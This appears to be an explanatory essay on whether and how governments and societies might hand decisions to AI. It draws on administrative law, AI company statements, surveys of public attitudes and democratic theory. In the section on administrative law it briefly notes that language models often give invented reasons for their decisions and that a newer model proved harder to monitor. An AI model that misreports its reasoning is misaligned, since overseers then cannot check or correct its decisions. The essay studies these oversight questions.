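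Institutions have also slowed machines in highly competitive industries. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive the main American share index down about 9 per cent in a day, much of it within a few minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped stop the fall, and regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. The pause applied to everyone on the exchange, so no firm could gain an advantage by ignoring it. People had set this limit in advance, and a machine enforced it because no person could have reacted quickly enough.

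An institution can also recover a skill it has stopped teaching. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and restored it in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It could do this because it still had officers who knew how to teach the subject.

These examples count against the claim that delegation always leads to permanent loss of control. But people could still do the work, a court or regulator had the power to intervene, and the system could not resist. A large handover might remove these conditions. For example, if a government no longer has staff who can calculate benefits, switching off the program stops everyone's payments.

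Slow adoption could give institutions time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, expect society to absorb it over decades. Offices have to reorganise their work and settle who is liable for errors before they can rely on a new system. AI companies have adopted the technology much faster, but their pace may be a poor guide to that of hospitals and ministries, which employ fewer engineers and face stricter rules.

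Laws can also reserve decisions for people. With some exceptions, European data protection law forbids organisations from letting a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is not binding and neither country can verify that the other is keeping it.

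Refusing to delegate can also lead to deaths. Close to 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical recent year. If driverless cars could prevent a third of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 13,000 avoidable deaths. Waymo's injury record makes such a reduction plausible, though not yet proven. This is a strong argument for letting software drive, but people can do that without giving up elections.

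### Conditions from administrative law

Legislatures have long had to delegate power to bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks for lessons in American administrative law, the rules that govern agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress cannot check all of an agency's technical work, and the agency may come to serve its own interests or those of the industry it regulates. People who delegate decisions about governing AI to AI systems would face both problems.

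Congress must give an agency a bounded mandate with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. It must explicitly grant any power over questions of great importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used this requirement to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a vague clause to make power companies shift away from coal. Caputo suggests that people should similarly limit each delegation to an AI system and reserve some matters for themselves, such as the level of risk at which a company must stop.

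An agency must also give the true reasons for its decision, not justifications it invented afterwards. Judges who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. Caputo hopes that examining a model's internal activity and chain of thought could provide a better guarantee of true reasons than people get from human agencies. Later evidence makes this condition the hardest to meet, because models often give invented reasons and OpenAI has found its newer model harder to monitor than the one before. A rule that requires true reasons would currently exclude most language models from making binding decisions about people.

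Agencies also have to publish proposed rules and respond to public comments. These comments can improve a rule, because a fisherman may know something about his harbour that no official does. An AI system could read every comment, which officials often struggle to do. Caputo would also require the system to address the comments, and somebody outside it would have to check that it had taken them into account.

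He applies these ideas to AI companies, which have to decide how dangerous a model must look before they test it more thoroughly. A system could research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject. It could also divide a company's limited testing resources among possible dangers, if it explained its choices and a person approved any very large change. He calls the analysis preliminary. He also stresses the benefits of delegation, arguing that a legislature that tried to do all its agencies' work would have no time to represent voters.

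The comparison between agencies and AI systems is weaker here. Agencies consist of people who may disagree with one another, resign in protest or testify to Congress, which copies of one model might never do. Courts take months or years to review a decision, and a fast system could have made millions more by then. Limits on an AI system therefore have to apply before it acts, such as a cap on how much of a budget it can move without approval.

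A law could also make the system's authority expire after two years unless parliament renews it. If legislators did nothing, authority would return to people, whereas under most delegations it stays with the system. But renewal can become a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. To make the vote meaningful, parliament would need a report on the system's errors and enough staff to take over the system's work if it voted against renewal.

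### Companies that argue for human control

Some of the companies that argue for human control are also automating their research as fast as they can. In November 2026, Altman called a gradual handover a terrible idea. At the time, OpenAI was using more than five days of agent work for each day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect AI agents to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

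Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Amodei has said that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this now because legislatures are too slow. He has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, the public would get its say only after the companies had made the most important decisions.

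The companies usually defend themselves by saying that a careless developer will overtake a careful one that stops. This may be true, but it describes the same competitive pressure that Ball and Kulveit warn about, so it supports their account of how people lose control. Anthropic's six-week delay and its 14-day limit on using new models for research are better evidence of restraint than any statement, because they slow the company down. But both measures are small, and Anthropic can abandon them at any time.

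Somebody would have to enforce stronger limits. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Ball called his position "human chauvinism" and argued that people should keep control of the civilisation they built. According to a hostile account in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, he suggested restricting some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive dangerous development underground. The magazine objects that this would give a few companies, presumably including his employer, a monopoly at taxpayers' expense. Ball would presumably reject that result, since he has written that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. But any body strong enough to limit AI everywhere would hold great power, and people would need a way to take that power back too.

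Obsolete accepts that if robots became strictly better surgeons, it might be wrong to let people operate, but it sees "a world of difference" between individuals who hand over specific decisions and a few technologists who permanently make that choice for everyone. Over time, individual decisions can also remove the choice for everyone. A patient who chooses a robot surgeon decides only for herself, but if nearly everyone does the same, hospitals will stop training human surgeons, and later patients will have nobody else to choose.

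## What surveys show about the decisions people would give to AI

While people still have a choice, pollsters can ask them which decisions they would give to AI. The answers vary so much with the question that both sides of the dispute can cite polls that support them.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in several European countries in January 2019 (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, 2019). One in four said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (IE University, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*).

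In January 2021, for its report *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), IE University asked people how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving "those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm" that would use their data "to maximise your interests". In the nine European countries covered, 51 per cent were in favour, though only 16 per cent strongly. Support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in Britain. In China 75 per cent were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were against.

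In a survey of 2,769 people in 11 European countries, 51 per cent supported having fewer lawmakers and replacing them with an algorithm. This is weaker evidence than news sites suggested when they reported that most Europeans wanted to replace lawmakers with AI. The question combined the two proposals, so people who only wanted fewer politicians had to accept the algorithm too. It also included the claim that the algorithm would serve respondents' interests, which is the main point in dispute, and it had no "don't know" option. If respondents were spread evenly across the countries, the margin of error was about 6 percentage points for each country and 2 for Europe as a whole, so support across Europe may have fallen short of a majority.

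The same people were much less keen on algorithms making decisions about them personally. Only 30 per cent of Europeans would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, and 25 per cent on their mortgage. For a medical diagnosis or a bail ruling, the figure was at most 20 per cent. People probably trusted an algorithm more with a country's laws than with these personal decisions partly because they were comparing it with politicians in the first case and with bank staff or doctors in the second. It may also matter that an algorithm with only some of the seats in parliament could be outvoted.

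The university asked different questions in its later surveys, so they can't show whether support has grown. In 2024 it described an app that knows a person's political opinions and suggests candidates, then asked, "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?" According to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), 21 per cent of all respondents and 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 said yes. In October 2025 it asked 3,010 people in ten countries whether they would prefer a human boss "who sometimes makes mistakes" or a flawless AI boss. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90 per cent chose the human. People may want things from a boss that they don't expect from a minister, such as sympathy when a child is ill, but the result suggests that better performance alone would not persuade everybody.

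### Chatbots against elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs online discussions about AI, surveyed about 1,050 people in 68 countries in May 2025. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

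The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots *more than* their representatives, but the separate answers about chatbots and officials show only that at least 30 per cent trusted their chatbot and did not trust officials. The index also reports that 55 per cent trust chatbots but only about 34 per cent trust AI companies. Some people therefore trust chatbots but not the companies that make them, even though those companies can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight.

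In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, which covered 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf as the way they would most like community decisions to be made. Half chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. Part of the gap may arise because the first question was about national representatives and the second was about community decisions. Still, many people seem to share Estlund's view that being right does not give someone the authority to decide for others.

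The project recruits people online, and two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. The project says this is not a nationally representative poll, so the percentages reveal little about any one country. The gap between the two answers is more informative because the same group of people gave both.

Many of the largest polls on AI do not address whether a person or an AI should make a given decision. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, but it measures how worried or excited people are about AI and whom they trust to regulate it. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and says that polling in November found broad support for more oversight. Someone who wants more oversight of AI companies could still be happy for software to process their tax return.

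### Tax returns, parole and war

In its 2024 survey, IE University listed six government tasks and asked, "Are you comfortable with the following decisions being made by AI?" More than 3,000 people in ten European countries took part (Davies, 2024).

| Decision | AI alone | AI with human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
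| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Support for giving a decision to AI is lower when a mistake would do more harm to the person concerned and when the decision calls for more judgement about that person. The survey can't separate the effects of these two factors. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where people were fairly open to AI for routine administration but less so for complex or discretionary decisions.

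In the ninth Global Dialogues round, 70.6 per cent of people said an AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 65.8 per cent said the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under. Around the end of 2020, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About six in ten opposed their use and about two in ten supported it. That poll predates current AI systems and the recent argument that democracies may need such weapons if their enemies have them.

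Most of the support in the table depends on human supervision, which did not prevent thousands of false fraud findings in Michigan. People who accept supervised AI for welfare payments may expect an official to study each case. If officials approve whatever the program proposes, those people are not getting what they agreed to. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that only 37 per cent of respondents to a 2025 survey of its member countries were confident that humans would keep oversight and final authority in critical areas.

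In surveys of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, respondents showed more support for AI that helps members of parliament make decisions than for AI or robots that make decisions in their place. British respondents were especially opposed to letting AI decide.

### Does distrust of politicians lead people to prefer AI?

Diego Rubio of IE University said the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians, according to TechCentral. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), his colleague Oscar Jonsson linked support for replacing lawmakers to a decades-long decline of belief in democracy. These explanations are plausible, but the 2021 report does not compare people who trust politicians with people who don't.

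Surveys that compare trust in government with support for AI find that the two tend to go together. In a study of British and Japanese views on parliament, people who trusted the government were more likely to support AI in politics, and fear of AI was the best predictor of opposition, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*. The OECD also found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI, although high-trust countries are not always more positive than low-trust ones.

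These findings are compatible because using AI in government is different from replacing the government with AI. People who trust ministers expect them to use AI sensibly, while people who despise ministers may not want them to have AI but might like AI to replace them. A scandal could therefore make it harder for a government to introduce AI in its offices while making more people want an AI system in charge.

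### What people do with a machine's advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people bet money on forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. People could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, which were sometimes their own. The model was more accurate but still made mistakes. People who had watched it make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

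Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019, under the name algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people, although the advice was the same.

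The two experiments differ in what participants saw and how they could use the advice. Logg's participants did not find out whether the advice was right, so they never saw the algorithm make a mistake. They could also follow it partly, while Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster or the other. In a later study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg's team found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

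People's willingness to let AI decide also depends on the kind of decision. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, war and driving, even when the results were good. People objected less if the machine only advised. This fits the polls, in which a large share of people want AI's help but very few want it to decide for them.

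Language models' errors are harder to see than errors in numerical forecasts. If a system forecasts 80 and the answer turns out to be 60, people can see that it was wrong, but they may never notice that a fluent argument led them to the wrong budget. In the "cognitive surrender" experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually accepted its wrong answers. Aversion to systems that make mistakes therefore protects people only from the mistakes they notice. It can also make them reject a good system. For example, someone who sees one driverless car crash on the news may go back to driving herself, although she is more likely to crash than the car is.

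### What earns trust when lives are at stake

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three imaginary AI systems with equal accuracy. One could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs truthfully, but one reasoned in a way that felt foreign and the other reasoned as a thoughtful person would. A majority preferred human-like reasoning for bail, medical allocation, military targeting and moral advice. People were most likely to have no preference when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings.

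The wording "thoughtful, informed person" may have attracted some votes, and the sample was small, with 150 people recruited online. A larger problem is that the researchers guaranteed a truthful explanation, while explanations from current language models come with no such guarantee. A model trained to sound like a thoughtful person could win the same trust regardless of how it reached its answer. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want developers to build systems whose reasoning people can verify.

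People may also trust a system because they have taught it what they value. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people in Singapore train an AI agent to decide on their behalf whether doctors should try to restart their hearts. The agent agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time across five invented illnesses. Relatives misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research the paper cites. That comparison favours the agent, because its users had just told it their preferences and could correct it, while a real proxy has to act when the patient can no longer correct it. Some participants wanted the agent only to help them think, and others would let it act as their proxy if a person approved its decisions.

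Sim and colleagues also cite evidence that people facing a possible loss are more willing to delegate to AI because they think it has no selfish motives. This belief may help explain why an algorithm in parliament appeals to people who think politicians are corrupt. But users cannot check the system's aims, and a company that wants more customers has good reason to encourage the belief.

### What a majority could authorise

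Surveys give little support to the claim that people are ready for AI to govern them. Hardly anyone who answered the most direct recent question wanted an AI to make community decisions. Surveys also show that people want a say in whether governments use AI. In a 2024 IE University survey, 86.5 per cent of European respondents said that governments should get citizens' approval before using AI even for tasks such as matching job seekers with jobs.

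Support in a poll does not amount to consent, however, because respondents answer in seconds, without hearing the other side, and nothing happens as a result. A referendum after a long public debate would be much better evidence of what people want, and would give a handover some of the legitimacy that a decision by a few companies lacks. Castro reports that Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". A referendum is such a process, so the phrase leaves open whether voters could use one to hand over the government to AI.

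Suppose 60 per cent vote for a permanent handover. The other 40 per cent would normally have to accept the result, and one of the main reasons is that they can try to win next time. A permanent handover takes that chance away. John Stuart Mill made a related argument about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because doing so destroys the freedom that would justify the choice.

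Parliaments have voted away their own power before. In March 1933 the German Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was not free, since the police had arrested many opposition deputies and stormtroopers surrounded the building. The act was supposed to expire after four years, but an expiry date protects people only if those who vote on renewal can still refuse. By then the Reichstag contained only Hitler's supporters and guests, and it renewed the act. West Germany's 1949 constitution therefore barred any majority from amending its basic democratic principles.

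Thomas Jefferson went further and doubted that any generation could bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used life expectancy tables to calculate that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that laws and public debts lapse after that. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones do, such as borrowing to repel an invasion, and that laws that kept expiring would cause constant disputes.

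Madison's reply explains why people may build dams and sign treaties that outlast them. It would also justify a handover that later voters could end. It does not justify one they could never end, because they could not act on their own view of whether they had benefited. Supporters can answer that refusing a handover binds later people too, since someone may die in 2040 of a disease that an AI-run health service would have prevented. That harm is real, but if people today refuse, the voters of 2040 can still choose such a service, whereas they could not leave it after an irreversible handover.
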